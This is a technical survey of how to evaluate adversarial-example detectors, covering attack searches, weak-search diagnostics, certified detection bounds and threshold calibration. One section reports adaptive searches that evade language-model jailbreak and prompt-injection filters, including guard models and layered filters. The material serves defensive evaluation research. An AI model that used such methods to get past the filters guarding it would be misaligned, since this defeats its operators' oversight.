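Without a detector, the standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). The algorithm uses the gradient of the classifier's loss to find the small change to each pixel that most moves the image towards label t. It takes a step in that direction, moves any pixel that exceeds the budget back to the limit, and repeats. This works because the algorithm optimises the complicated function, the classifier, and the only constraint, the budget, is simple. A detector adds a second complicated function, so at least one of the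 two has to become a constraint, and ordinary gradient descent can't handle a constraint that complicated.

The usual workaround is to minimise a weighted sum, the classifier's loss plus λ times the detector's score. Bryniarski and colleagues call its main weakness "perturbation waste": the search spends its budget on a condition that the image already meets. Suppose that each condition holds when its figure is below zero:

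| Altered image | Classifier condition | Detector condition | Sum with λ = 1 | Sum with λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.105 |
| B | +0.2 | −3.0 | −2.8 | +0.05 |

Image A is a successful attack. Image B easily evades the detector but doesn't fool the classifier. Minimising the sum leads to B when λ = 1 and to A when λ = 0.05. But the right λ differs between images, and a single search may need one value at the start and another at the end.

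Bryniarski and colleagues proposed two alternatives. *Selective* gradient descent works only on a condition that the image doesn't yet meet: on the classifier until it gives label t, and then on the detector. However, each step against the detector may undo the last step against the classifier. *Orthogonal* projected gradient descent removes the part of each step that would affect the other function. If a is the direction that helps most against the classifier, and b the direction that lowers the detector's score fastest, a step against the classifier becomes:

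**a − (a·b / b·b) b**

For example, let a be (3, 1) and b be (−1, 1). Their dot product a·b is −2, so a step along a would raise the detector's score. The formula gives (2, 2), which is at right angles to b. A small step in this direction leaves the detector's score almost unchanged and still makes progress against the classifier. If a and b point in exactly opposite directions, the formula gives zero and the search stalls.

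Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, used both methods to train detectors. They repeatedly generated images that fooled the classifier and the detector, and trained the detector on them. This improved detection of adaptive attacks on three image datasets. Such a detector should also be tested with a search that wasn't used to train it, because it may have learned to recognise only the kind of attack that the training search tends to find.

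### Four image detectors in 2021

For the four detectors that Bryniarski and colleagues attacked, this table gives the joint success rate (SR@N) of each search separately, at two budgets:

| Detector | Search | ε = 0.01, FPR 5% | ε = 0.01, FPR 50% | ε = 0.031, FPR 5% | ε = 0.031, FPR 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Orthogonal | 100% | 93% | 100% | 92% |
| Honeypot | Selective | 99.8% | 51% | 99.6% | 63% |
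| Dense Layer Analysis | Orthogonal | 37% | 16% | 100% | 72% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | Selective | 83% | 44% | 100% | 87% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | Orthogonal | 93% | 77% | 100% | 98% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | Selective | 91% | 49% | 100% | 89% |
| Steganalysis (simplified) | Orthogonal | 99% | 54% | 100% | 62% |

At the larger budget, about 8/255, every search succeeded at least 99.6% of the time at a 5% false-positive rate. A simple attack that ignored the detector made Honeypot look much more effective. It cut the classifier's accuracy to 6%, but the detector separated the altered images from natural ones almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.994.

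Neither search was always better. On Dense Layer Analysis at the smaller budget, evaluators who stopped after the orthogonal search would have greatly overestimated the detector, even though that search was a new method designed for the purpose.

The steganalysis result is weaker evidence about the original detector. Gradients can't pass through that detector's rounding step, and its final stage is also unsuitable for gradient search, so Bryniarski and colleagues smoothed the rounding step and replaced the final stage with a small neural network. For Honeypot and Dense Layer Analysis, they sent the altered images to the detectors' designers, who confirmed that the attacks worked.

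### The layer-inconsistency detector

By 2025, designers were using orthogonal PGD to test new detectors. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) introduced a detector based on the idea that a manipulated image changes a classifier's internal activity abruptly at a few layers. Its first score comes from small networks that try to reconstruct the activity of earlier layers from the last one, and rises when the reconstruction errors are large and concentrated in a few layers. The second measures how much the classifier's output changes under slight transformations of the image, compared with the change inside the network. The detector combines both scores and needs only benign images for training.

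The detector's area under the curve was at least 95.95% in all reported cases against standard CIFAR-10 attacks that ignored it, and reached 99.99% for one set of attacks. Yun and colleagues then attacked the classifier and detector together. They report robust accuracy, which here means the share of images the classifier initially got right on which the attacker cannot both fool the classifier and evade the detector.

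With orthogonal PGD and a budget of 0.01, robust accuracy was 75.4% at a false-positive rate of 5% and 99.6% at 50%. The results at 8/255 were much lower, and a weighted sum lowered them further:

| System and search at 8/255 | FPR 5% | FPR 25% | FPR 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, orthogonal PGD | 33.7% | – | 80.8% |
| Detector, weighted sum, λ = 0.25 | 23.4% | 54.3% | 74.8% |
| Detector, weighted sum, λ = 0.5 | 22.6% | 51.2% | 73.0% |
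| Detector, weighted sum, λ = 1 | 20.7% | 44.5% | 68.5% |
| Detector and adversarially trained classifier, weighted sum, λ = 1 | 93.3% | 94.0% | 96.3% |

Here the weighted sum found more attacks than orthogonal PGD, the method meant to replace it. Part of the difference may arise because the weighted-sum attacker accepted any wrong label. Another possible reason is that the direction that fools the classifier conflicts strongly with the direction that lowers the detector's first score. Yun and colleagues compared the two directions on 1,000 attacked images and found a median cosine of −0.76, where −1 means exactly opposite. At that cosine, removing the conflicting part of a step leaves only about 65% of its length.

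Robust accuracy also fell each time λ rose. The largest weight tried was λ = 1, and a larger one might lower robust accuracy further, so 20.7% is still only an upper bound.

Comparisons with older detectors need the same caution. Yun and colleagues list Dense Layer Analysis with a robust accuracy of 62.6% at the smaller budget and a 5% false-positive rate. This matches Bryniarski's result for the orthogonal attack, but the result for the selective attack would put robust accuracy at 17%.

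The last row of the table uses a classifier trained on manipulated images, which may account for much of the increase from 20.7% to 93.3%. BEYOND, an earlier detector, had a robust accuracy of 19.5% by itself at a false-positive rate of 25%, less than a random alarm with the same rate would guarantee. With a classifier trained on manipulated images, it reached 93.2%, less than a point below the new detector.

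To work out how much the detector contributes, evaluators need the classifier's robust accuracy without a detector, under an equally strong attack. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) measured robust accuracies between 47% and 64% for five robust classifiers at the same budget, using the better of two attacks on each. The combination of classifier and detector may do better because fooling a robust classifier takes changes that are easier to detect. It may also be harder for this search to optimise against, and given Tramèr's reduction from detection to classification, the high figure is worth testing with a stronger attack.

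### Signs of a weak search

Evaluators can check whether their search has the properties that a perfect search would have. Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for this, but they warn that its items are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation.

Giving an attack more steps should never help the defender, as long as the search keeps the best attack it has found. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) points out that the original evaluation of Sabre, a defence for image classifiers, failed this check, because the classifier was more accurate after a 100-step attack than after a one-step attack. *PASA* (2024) reports that increasing an attack on its detector from 40 steps to 100 caused no significant fall in detection. This suggests that 40 steps were enough, although a search with the wrong objective can also stop improving.

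Pintor and colleagues automated several such checks. One flags a search as unfinished if its last ten steps account for at least 1% of its total progress. They also found that the PGD code in four widely used software libraries returned the last image instead of the best one, so it could discard an attack that had already succeeded.

Correcting such faults had large effects. These are some of their results on 100 images per defence:

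| Defence | Robust accuracy, original attack | After repairs | Main faults in the original attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector from Yu and colleagues | 77% | 1% | Too few steps, badly scaled gradients |
| Deep Neural Rejection (a detector) | 75% | 3% | Too few steps, search stuck on images that the detector rejects |
| Ensemble of classifiers | 48% | 0% | Only ten steps |
| JPEG compression before classification | 74% | 1% | Search ignored the compression |

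Automated attacks can have similar problems. Pintor and colleagues ran a standard attack on the first detector with two loss functions, using the same images and budget. Robust accuracy was 3% with one loss function and 68% with the other.

A larger budget shouldn't raise detection either, since it allows every attack the smaller one does. For Honeypot at a false-positive rate of 50%, orthogonal search succeeded 93% of the time at the smaller budget and 92% at the larger one. The drop is small enough to be sampling error, but a perfect search on the same images would never succeed less often at the larger budget.

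With no limit on the changes, the attack should always succeed, because the attacker can replace the picture with a different natural picture that the detector accepts. A search that fails even then must be stuck. Pintor and colleagues tried this on ten images for each of six published models, and the attack failed at least twice on every model. They called all six evaluations unreliable, which may be too strong, because the check doesn't measure how much a better search would lower robust accuracy under the original limit.

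Gradient-free search is another way to check whether the gradients are reliable. It tries changes to the input and keeps those that help, using only the detector's output, so it has less information than a search with gradients and should do worse. If it does better, the gradients are probably misleading, perhaps because the detector rounds its inputs or adds random noise. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, flags a model if a gradient-free attack beats the gradient-based ones. Gradient-free searches need many more queries, however, so if one doesn't do better, that is only weak evidence that the gradients are sound.

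The gradient-free search also has to target the detector. Yun and colleagues ran one with 1,000 queries per image, which reduced the undefended classifier's robust accuracy to 5.5% but left the guarded system's at 97.6%. The search used only the classifier's outputs and did not optimize for a lower detector score, so it could not show whether misleading gradients in the detector had weakened the other attacks. Yun and colleagues list stronger attacks on the detector as future work.

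Evaluators can also test the search on a problem with a known answer. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes modifying a defence so that a successful attack is certain to exist, then running the same search on it. If the search finds nothing, its failure against the real defence is little evidence that the defence is robust. Even a search that passes every check may miss attacks, so the lowest detection probability it finds is still only an upper bound on the true minimum.

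### Static and adaptive tests of language-model filters

Many language model filters scan prompts or responses and block those that look like attempts to misuse the model. Others check for prompt injections, instructions hidden in a document or web page that the model processes. An attacker can only change text by whole characters or words, so gradients are less useful than they are for images. Nasr and colleagues describe most automated searches as a loop that proposes attacks, scores them against the defended system, and uses the promising ones to propose more. A language model can write the proposed attacks.

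Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, show how much a static test can differ from an adaptive one. They set the filters with adjustable thresholds to block 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions. They then tested each filter on 100 harmful requests, presented in three ways:

| Filter | Unmodified requests blocked | Blocked with one fixed suffix | Blocked after a search against the filter |
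|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter, which flags improbable text | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Probe of the model's middle layer | 89% | 22% | 0% |
| Probe of an early layer | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Guard model, a language model trained to classify requests | 98% | 98% | 96% |

The likelihood filter could look perfect or useless depending on the attack. The guard model seemed robust to every attack, partly because of the search used to find them. That search recombined sentences from a fixed pool and succeeded against the guard model in 3% of attempts. A second search, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, succeeded in 19%. At least one of the two succeeded in 64 of 300 attempts (21%), so an attacker with both searches succeeds about seven times as often as an attacker with only the first.

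Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive searches against four commercial or published prompt-injection filters, with access to each filter's decision and confidence score. The searches succeeded more than 90% of the time against three filters and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. Many of the successful texts looked harmless out of context, and catching them would have caused many more false alarms.

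Knowing how the defence works can help an attacker, as can feedback from it. MELON, another detector in the study, runs the model a second time without the user's request and looks for actions that appear in both runs. The search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about this method and 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

An adaptive test isn't necessarily stronger than a static one. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent, which checks an AI agent's actions against a policy rather than classifying text. A standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time, compared with 2.6% for an attack written for Progent. An adaptive attacker can also use the standard attack, so 2.6% can't be the worst case. Choosing the more successful attack for each of the three applications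 tested gives 4.8%. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that their low figure may reflect a weak attack, and suggest that disguising the instructions also made the agent less likely to follow them.

### How hard the attacker tried

A longer search can only lower the bound, so an evaluation has to state how much searching produced its figure. Alotaibi and Ahmed report a median of 720 attempts per request for their first search and 24 for the second. The second search did better against the guard model with a thirtieth of the attempts, which makes that result more informative. It did much worse against the other filters, possibly because it made fewer attempts.

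The number of attempts can greatly change the measured success rate. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, which succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. The slower rise suggests that some tasks were much harder to attack than others, but a test with one attempt would still have missed most of the attacks that succeeded within 100 attempts.

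A search can also improve after appearing to stall. Nasr and colleagues attacked Data Sentinel, a defence that checks whether a model can still repeat a secret word after reading a suspicious text. Their search scored poorly at first, then found a few partial successes and improved quickly. Evaluators who stopped during the early flat period might have concluded that the search had converged.

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On a selection of scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time and the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The 100% counts the best of many people's attempts, so a typical participant may not have beaten the search. But it shows that attacks existed where the search found none. The search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its proposals, and newer models may have narrowed the gap.

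### Attacking layered filters

Operators often use several filters in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Attacking each filter separately can underestimate how often attacks get past the combined system. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested six layers, without the guard model, and first estimated the attack success rate by counting the requests that got past every layer in separate attacks. The estimate was 47%, but direct attacks on the combined system succeeded 57% of the time. The strongest single layer had let through 65%, so stacking the layers lowered the success rate by 8 percentage points rather than the estimated 18.

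Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between layers. This is plausible for layers that alter the prompt or the model's response, but they found a similar gap for two filters that only read the prompt, where the estimate was 65% and the direct result was 72%. A prompt that gets past both filters also gets past each one alone, so a perfect search couldn't succeed against the pair more often than estimated.

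Randomness in the search can explain the difference. With no filters, separate runs of the same search each succeeded on about 74% of requests, but the correlation between runs was only 0.62, so two runs both succeeded on about 67% of requests (0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26). Combining separate runs therefore makes it look as if something blocked seven percentage points of attacks, even though there were no filters. Evaluators can reduce this error by testing every prompt they find against every filter, but they still need to attack the combined system directly.

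Attacks on the full seven-layer system, including the guard model, succeeded 2% of the time, but the system also refused 83% of a set of benign prompts. When the layers protected Llama-2, a model that refuses harmful requests more readily, none of 300 attempts succeeded. Alotaibi and Ahmed report that they found no successful attack within the stated search budget, rather than reporting a success rate of zero.

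## Proving a floor on detection

A failed search can't show that no better attack exists, but a proof sometimes can. A certificate is a proof that, at a given threshold, no attack in the admissible set has a detection probability below some number c. Combined with any attack π̂ that a search has found, it gives a range for the worst case:

**c ≤ min over π in Π of P(alarm | π) ≤ P(alarm | π̂)**

If the proven floor c is 60% and the best known attack raises an alarm 75% of the time, the worst-case detection probability is between 60% and 75%. A better proof can raise the floor, and a better search for attacks can lower the ceiling. If the floor ends up above the ceiling, someone has made a mistake, perhaps by using an attack from outside the allowed set.

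For each input in a test set, testers usually try to prove that every permitted attack raises an alarm, then report the share of inputs for which the proof succeeds. This share is a floor because the detector may still catch every permitted attack on an input when the proof fails. As with any worst-case figure, testers should report the false-positive rate with it.

### Enumerating the attacks

If an attacker can switch at most two of 30 yes-or-no features, each input has 466 possible versions. Testers can run the detector on all of them, which makes the floor and ceiling on detection equal.

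An attacker can add 20 tokens (words or parts of words) to a prompt in far too many ways to check them all, but the defender can check every way of removing an addition. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, built a procedure called erase-and-check around an ordinary filter for harmful prompts. If the attacker can add text only at the end, the procedure runs the filter on the whole prompt, then without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to 20. It raises an alarm if the filter flags any version. One version must be the original harmful prompt, so the procedure catches every prompt that the filter would have caught without the addition.

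The floor is therefore the filter's detection rate on unaltered harmful prompts, which testers can measure without running any attacks. With Llama 2 as the filter, the floor was 92%, and the procedure flagged 3% of safe prompts. With DistilBERT, a smaller model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task, the figures were 100% and 2%. Each extra version of a prompt can trigger a false alarm, so they also trained DistilBERT to accept shortened safe prompts.

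The number of versions grows quickly if the attacker has more freedom. For a 100-token prompt with up to 20 added tokens, the procedure has to check:

| Where the attacker can add tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 1,811 |
| Anywhere, separately | about 7 × 10²⁰ |

Kumar and colleagues also tried checking a random selection of the versions. Checking 30% of them still caught more than 90% of the prompts from one attack algorithm. The provable floor is much lower, because a random 30% includes the original prompt only about 30% of the time.

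The certificate covers only added text. An attacker who rewrites the request can look for a wording that the filter misses, and erase-and-check does not guarantee detection of that wording.

### Masking every patch position

In a patch attack, the attacker replaces everything inside a small square of an image, like a sticker on a traffic sign. The budget limits the size of the square but not its position or contents. The defender prepares a set of masks such that at least one completely covers the patch, wherever it is. The detector applies each mask to a separate copy of the image, classifies the copies, and raises an alarm if any of them gets a different label from the unmasked image.

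Suppose the classifier labels every masked copy of the original image correctly, and the attacker then adds a patch that makes the classifier mislabel the unmasked image. One mask covers the whole patch, so the copy with that mask is the same as it was before the attack and still gets the correct label. This label differs from the unmasked image's label, so the detector raises an alarm.

An early version, *PatchGuard++* (2021), ignores a disagreement if the classifier isn't confident about the masked copy. This reduces false alarms, but it also reduces the number of images that the method can certify. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduces HiCert, which raises an alarm for any disagreement and also when a masked copy has the same label as the whole image but a confidence below a threshold τ. This lets it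 certify images for which some masked copies get a wrong label, as long as the confidence in every wrong label is below τ. If a patch changes the label of such an image, the masked copy that hides the patch either disagrees with the attacked image or agrees with low confidence, and HiCert raises an alarm in both cases.

These are their results on ImageNet for a patch covering 2% of the image. The third column adds up the alarms on correctly and incorrectly classified images:

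| Alarm rule | Images certified | Alarms, all benign images | Alarms, correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.5 | 61.4% | 8.0% | 5.6% |
| Any disagreement | 69.3% | 24.1% | 16.0% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 81.6% | 34.9% | 25.6% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 93.8% | 56.6% | 48.6% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 97.5% | 86.1% | 83.4% |

Zhou and colleagues count only the last column as false alarms, since an alarm on a misclassified image stops a wrong answer. By either count, the highest floors come with many false alarms. Raising τ from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the floor by 16 points and the share of benign images that HiCert flags by 51 points.

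Zhou and colleagues also ran a real patch attack. On ImageNet, it defeated the "any disagreement" rule on more than a quarter of the images tested, which puts the ceiling below 75%. The floor for that rule is 69%, so a better proof or attack could move either bound by less than 6 points. On traffic signs, the attack succeeded on 6.8% to 18.8% of images, depending on the patch size. The floor for the smallest patch was about 74%, so the gap there could be as wide as 19 points.

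### Interval bounds

If the attacker can change every pixel slightly, no mask will hide the change. Interval bound propagation instead calculates the range of values that each part of a neural network could take. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) applies it to a detector of images that belong to none of a classifier's classes. The detector flags an image if the classifier isn't confident in any label, so the attacker tries to raise the confidence by changing each pixel value by at most ε.

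The calculation starts with a range from x − ε to x + ε for each pixel value x. To find the highest value a neuron can take, it uses the upper end of each input with a positive weight and the lower end of each input with a negative weight. Suppose a neuron subtracts an input between 0.3 and 0.5 from an input between 0.4 and 0.6. Its result is between −0.1 and 0.3. If the neuron replaces negative results with zero, as many do, its output is between 0 and 0.3. The calculation repeats this for each layer and ends with an upper limit on the classifier's confidence.

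The limit is always valid but can be much too high. If the next layer subtracts two identical copies of that neuron, the true result is always zero, but the calculated range is −0.3 to 0.3 because the method treats the copies as independent. Errors like this build up from layer to layer, so for ordinary networks the limit is usually useless. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore trained their networks, called GOOD, to keep the calculated limit low.

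The table compares GOOD with ACET, which trains on attacked images, and Outlier Exposure, which trains on unaltered images from outside the classes. It gives the area under the ROC curve on unaltered images, the area under the strongest attack tried, and the guaranteed area:

| Classifier's images | Images to flag | Detector | Unaltered | Attacked | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, ε = 0.03 | CIFAR-10 | GOOD | 99.7% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
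| House numbers, ε = 0.03 | CIFAR-10 | ACET | 100.0% | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| Handwritten digits, ε = 0.3 | Handwritten letters | GOOD | 99.0% | 53.8% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.01 | CIFAR-100 | GOOD (80% version) | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.01 | CIFAR-100 | ACET | 90.7% | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.01 | CIFAR-100 | Outlier Exposure | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0.0% |

For GOOD, the floor and ceiling are 0.3 points apart on house numbers but 50 points apart on handwritten letters, so on letters the detector might be anywhere from nearly useless to about as good as chance.

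On CIFAR-10, GOOD's floor of 42.3% is above Outlier Exposure's ceiling of 11.0%, so GOOD has the better worst case, and no future attack can change that. However, 42.3% is still below the 50% of a random ranking. GOOD and ACET can't be ranked this way because, although ACET withstood the attack better, its worst case could be anywhere from 0% to 74.5%.

The "80% version" applies the worst-case training to the easiest 80% of the outside images. Applying it to all of them raised the guaranteed area from 42.3% to 54.2% but lowered the area on unaltered images from 85.6% to 70.0%. A later paper, *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021), reports guarantees without this loss. A guaranteed area doesn't give a floor at any particular false-positive rate. To get one, testers would count the images whose confidence limit stays below the detector's threshold.

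### Bounds on how fast the output changes

Another approach limits how much the network's output can change for a given change in its input. This limit is the network's Lipschitz constant, L. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on networks designed to have a known limit, these networks can provide a certificate in a single run.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, turned this limit into a detector. Their score is the margin, the gap between the classifier's highest and second-highest outputs. To change the label, an attacker has to close the original margin and open a new one in favour of the wrong label. A change of L2 length ε can move the gap between two outputs by at most √2·L·ε, so:

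**margin after the attack ≤ √2·L·ε − margin before the attack**

The original margin can't be negative, so every successful attack ends with a margin of at most √2·L·ε. A detector that flags all margins up to that value catches every label-changing attack within the budget. On a CIFAR-10 network with L = 1, Zhang and colleagues measured these false-positive rates for a certified detection rate of 100%:

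| Budget ε (L2) | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5% |
| 0.3 | 31.5% |
| 0.5 | 58.5% |
| 1.0 | 95.0% |

No useful value of L is known for ordinary networks, so Zhang and colleagues estimate one near each input. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, one of their detectors caught all the attacks they tried with a budget of 0.1, at a false-positive rate of 29.5%. They describe 76.4% of those attacks as certified.

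The 76.4% is the share of the generated attacks for which the local estimate was high enough for the proof to apply. It is not a floor on worst-case detection, because an attacker could look for a different altered version of the same image where the estimate is too low. The adaptive attack maximised the margin but didn't try to lower the estimate. It never evaded the detectors on CIFAR-10 and did so at most 2.8% of the time on ImageNet. These results are evidence from a search, so they don't prove a floor.

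### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs no knowledge of what happens inside the detector. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, developed the standard version for classifiers, and the same result applies to an alarm. The defender adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every value of the input before running the detector. If the alarm then sounds with probability p, after any change to the input of L2 length at most ε it sounds with probability at least:

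**Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ)**

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For p = 0.99 and σ = ε = 0.5, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and ε/σ is 1, so the floor is Φ(1.33), or about 91%. Doubling ε to 1 lowers the floor to about 63%.

The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson rule in reverse:

1. Fix a change δ of length ε. The noisy versions of the original input form a cloud centred on x, and those of the attacked input form an identical cloud centred on x + δ.
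2. The detector raises an alarm on some region that contains a share p of the first cloud. Among all such regions, find the one that contains the least of the second cloud.
3. By the Neyman–Pearson rule, this region consists of the points where the second cloud is least dense relative to the first. These are the points on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ.
4. The boundary is Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the centre of the first cloud. The second centre is ε/σ standard deviations closer to it, which gives the formula.

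No real detector can do worse than this worst possible region. The bound can't be improved without knowing more about the detector, because a detector with exactly this region would meet it.

*Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) applies a related bound directly to an anomaly score. The method runs the detector on many noisy copies of the input and compares a percentile of the scores, such as the median, with the threshold. A change of length σ cannot lower the median below the original 16th percentile. If at least 84% of the noisy copies score above the threshold before the attack, no such change can prevent the alarm.

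Testers can only estimate p from a finite number of noisy copies. Even if all 200 copies raise an alarm, testers can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 96.6%. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) used 200 copies because each one requires running a language model. With σ = 0.25, that sample size limits the certified distance to about 0.46, however stable the detector is.

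Noise can also raise the false-positive rate. In the earlier Gaussian example, the detector caught 75% of attacks with a shift of 3 at a false-positive rate of 1%. Adding noise with σ = 1 to the score raises the false-positive rate to 5%. Raising the threshold to restore the 1% rate cuts detection to 42%.

Taking a vote over many noisy copies avoids this loss in the Gaussian example, but noise can still hide details that a neural network needs. In Cohen and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, accuracy on unaltered images was 67% with σ = 0.25, 57% with σ = 0.5 and 44% with σ = 1. Zhang and colleagues used smoothing as a detector on CIFAR-10, flagging every image it couldn't certify at a distance of 0.1. This flagged 53% of attacked images and 60% of benign ones, which is worse than flagging images at random. They hadn't trained that classifier on noisy images. Training on noisy images improved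 detection, but the false-positive rate remained higher than for their own detectors.

Li found a similar need for training on noisy data, which raised the share of network traffic samples that smoothing could certify with the correct label from 14–57% to 68–100% on two datasets. Li also added noise only to the features an attacker can set directly, such as packet sizes, because noise elsewhere made the smoothed classifier less decisive without covering any real attack.

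### Attacks that certificates miss

The certified set often leaves out easy attacks. Li's features include network packet flags, each either 0 or 1. Flipping one flag moves the input by a distance of 1, which is more than the median certified distance at any noise level tested (0.45 to 0.96), so the certificate for a typical sample doesn't cover this attack. Yet Li lists flags among the features an attacker can set precisely.

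Certified accuracy on images can also be low at distances well below the attack budget. Cohen and colleagues' certified accuracy on ImageNet fell to 12% at an L2 distance of 3, about a quarter of the distance an attacker can reach by changing every pixel value by 8/255.

For sensor readings, a small delay can produce a large L2 distance. Liu and colleagues extend their certificate to dynamic time warping, a distance measure that allows for stretching and shifting in time. But their formula gives a certified distance of zero unless the L2 certificate is large enough relative to how much the readings vary over short periods. Signals that change quickly may therefore get no guarantee.

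Certificates for language-model filters can also cover changes that no attacker can make directly. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) raised the share of prompts with a certificate from 41% to 68%, but those certificates cover small changes to the numerical vectors that represent tokens. An attacker changes the text instead, and replacing one word can move its vector further than the certified distance.

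Some newer methods weaken the guarantee to save computation. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) replaces a computationally intensive certificate with a check that needs less computation, and tunes the check to keep the average rate of wrong approvals below a chosen limit. If the check approves 80% of inputs and wrongly approves at most 5% of all inputs, the floor is 75% on average. The limit is not guaranteed for any particular kind of input, so an attacker who can choose the input could concentrate on those the check wrongly approves.

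Guarantees for malware detectors weaken as the attacker is allowed to change more of a program. *RS-Del* (2023) certifies detectors against a limited number of inserted, deleted or replaced bytes, with the false-positive rate set at 0.5%. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) considers larger blocks of new content. Its certified accuracy falls to zero once the attacker can insert as much material as the original program contained. Doubling a program's size may be easy for an attacker, and the certificate then guarantees no minimum detection rate.

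## Measuring false positives on benign inputs

A detection figure, whether it comes from a search or a proof, applies only at a particular threshold. Evaluators normally choose that threshold using benign data alone, so their choice of benign inputs affects both the worst-case detection probability and the false-positive rate.

### Setting the threshold and leaving it alone

To set a threshold for an FPR of α, evaluators run the detector on a calibration set of benign inputs and find the score that only a fraction α of them exceed. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write this as a quantile:

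**τ = the (1 − α) quantile of the detector's scores on the calibration set**

With 1,000 calibration inputs and an α of 1%, the threshold is the eleventh-highest score, which leaves ten inputs above it. The evaluators then freeze the threshold, measure the FPR on a second set of benign inputs, and only then run the attacks. They need the second set because the threshold was chosen to make the FPR on the calibration set 1%.

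In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) applied this procedure to three published prompt-injection detectors. He set each threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores on one public set of benign prompts, then kept it for several kinds of attack. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%, depending on the detector and the attack. On average, the detectors gave the missed attacks a 1% or lower probability of being attacks, so an operator would probably have to lower the threshold almost to zero to catch most of them.

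Setting a separate threshold for each attack would hide this variation. Suppose 1% of benign inputs score above 0.8 and 30% score above 0.35. If attack A usually scores 0.9 and attack B usually scores 0.4, an evaluator can report high detection of both by using 0.8 for A and 0.35 for B. But an operator doesn't know which attack is coming and has to pick one threshold. A threshold of 0.8 usually misses B, and 0.35 flags 30% of benign inputs. In the MEAD results, Feature Squeezing needed a far higher FPR for the Gini attack than for the other three, so an operator who wants the same detection of all four has to accept that higher FPR.

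Choosing the threshold on the test data is a subtler mistake. If evaluators try many thresholds and report the best result, they have fitted the threshold to chance features of one sample, and to attacks that a real attacker may not use. In *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, Shire and Kim (2026) avoided this by choosing thresholds on separate validation data. They picked the threshold with the highest F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real. However, about half of the validation inputs were attacks, so this rule weighs missed attacks against false alarms as if attacks were as common as ordinary prompts. The chosen threshold was also unstable, ranging from 0.01 to 0.904 when they trained the same neural network five times with different random seeds.

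### Curated prompts and real users

Tehabsim and colleagues tested whether a threshold set on clean benign data keeps its false-positive rate on prompts from real users. They used five detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a language model to ignore its safety training. Four of the detectors examine the model's internal activity: MTK, GradSafe, HiddenDetect and a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on that activity). The fifth, windowed perplexity, flags improbable text.

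They set each threshold for an FPR of 5% using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then measured the FPR on 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The columns show which language model each detector was protecting:

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
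| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

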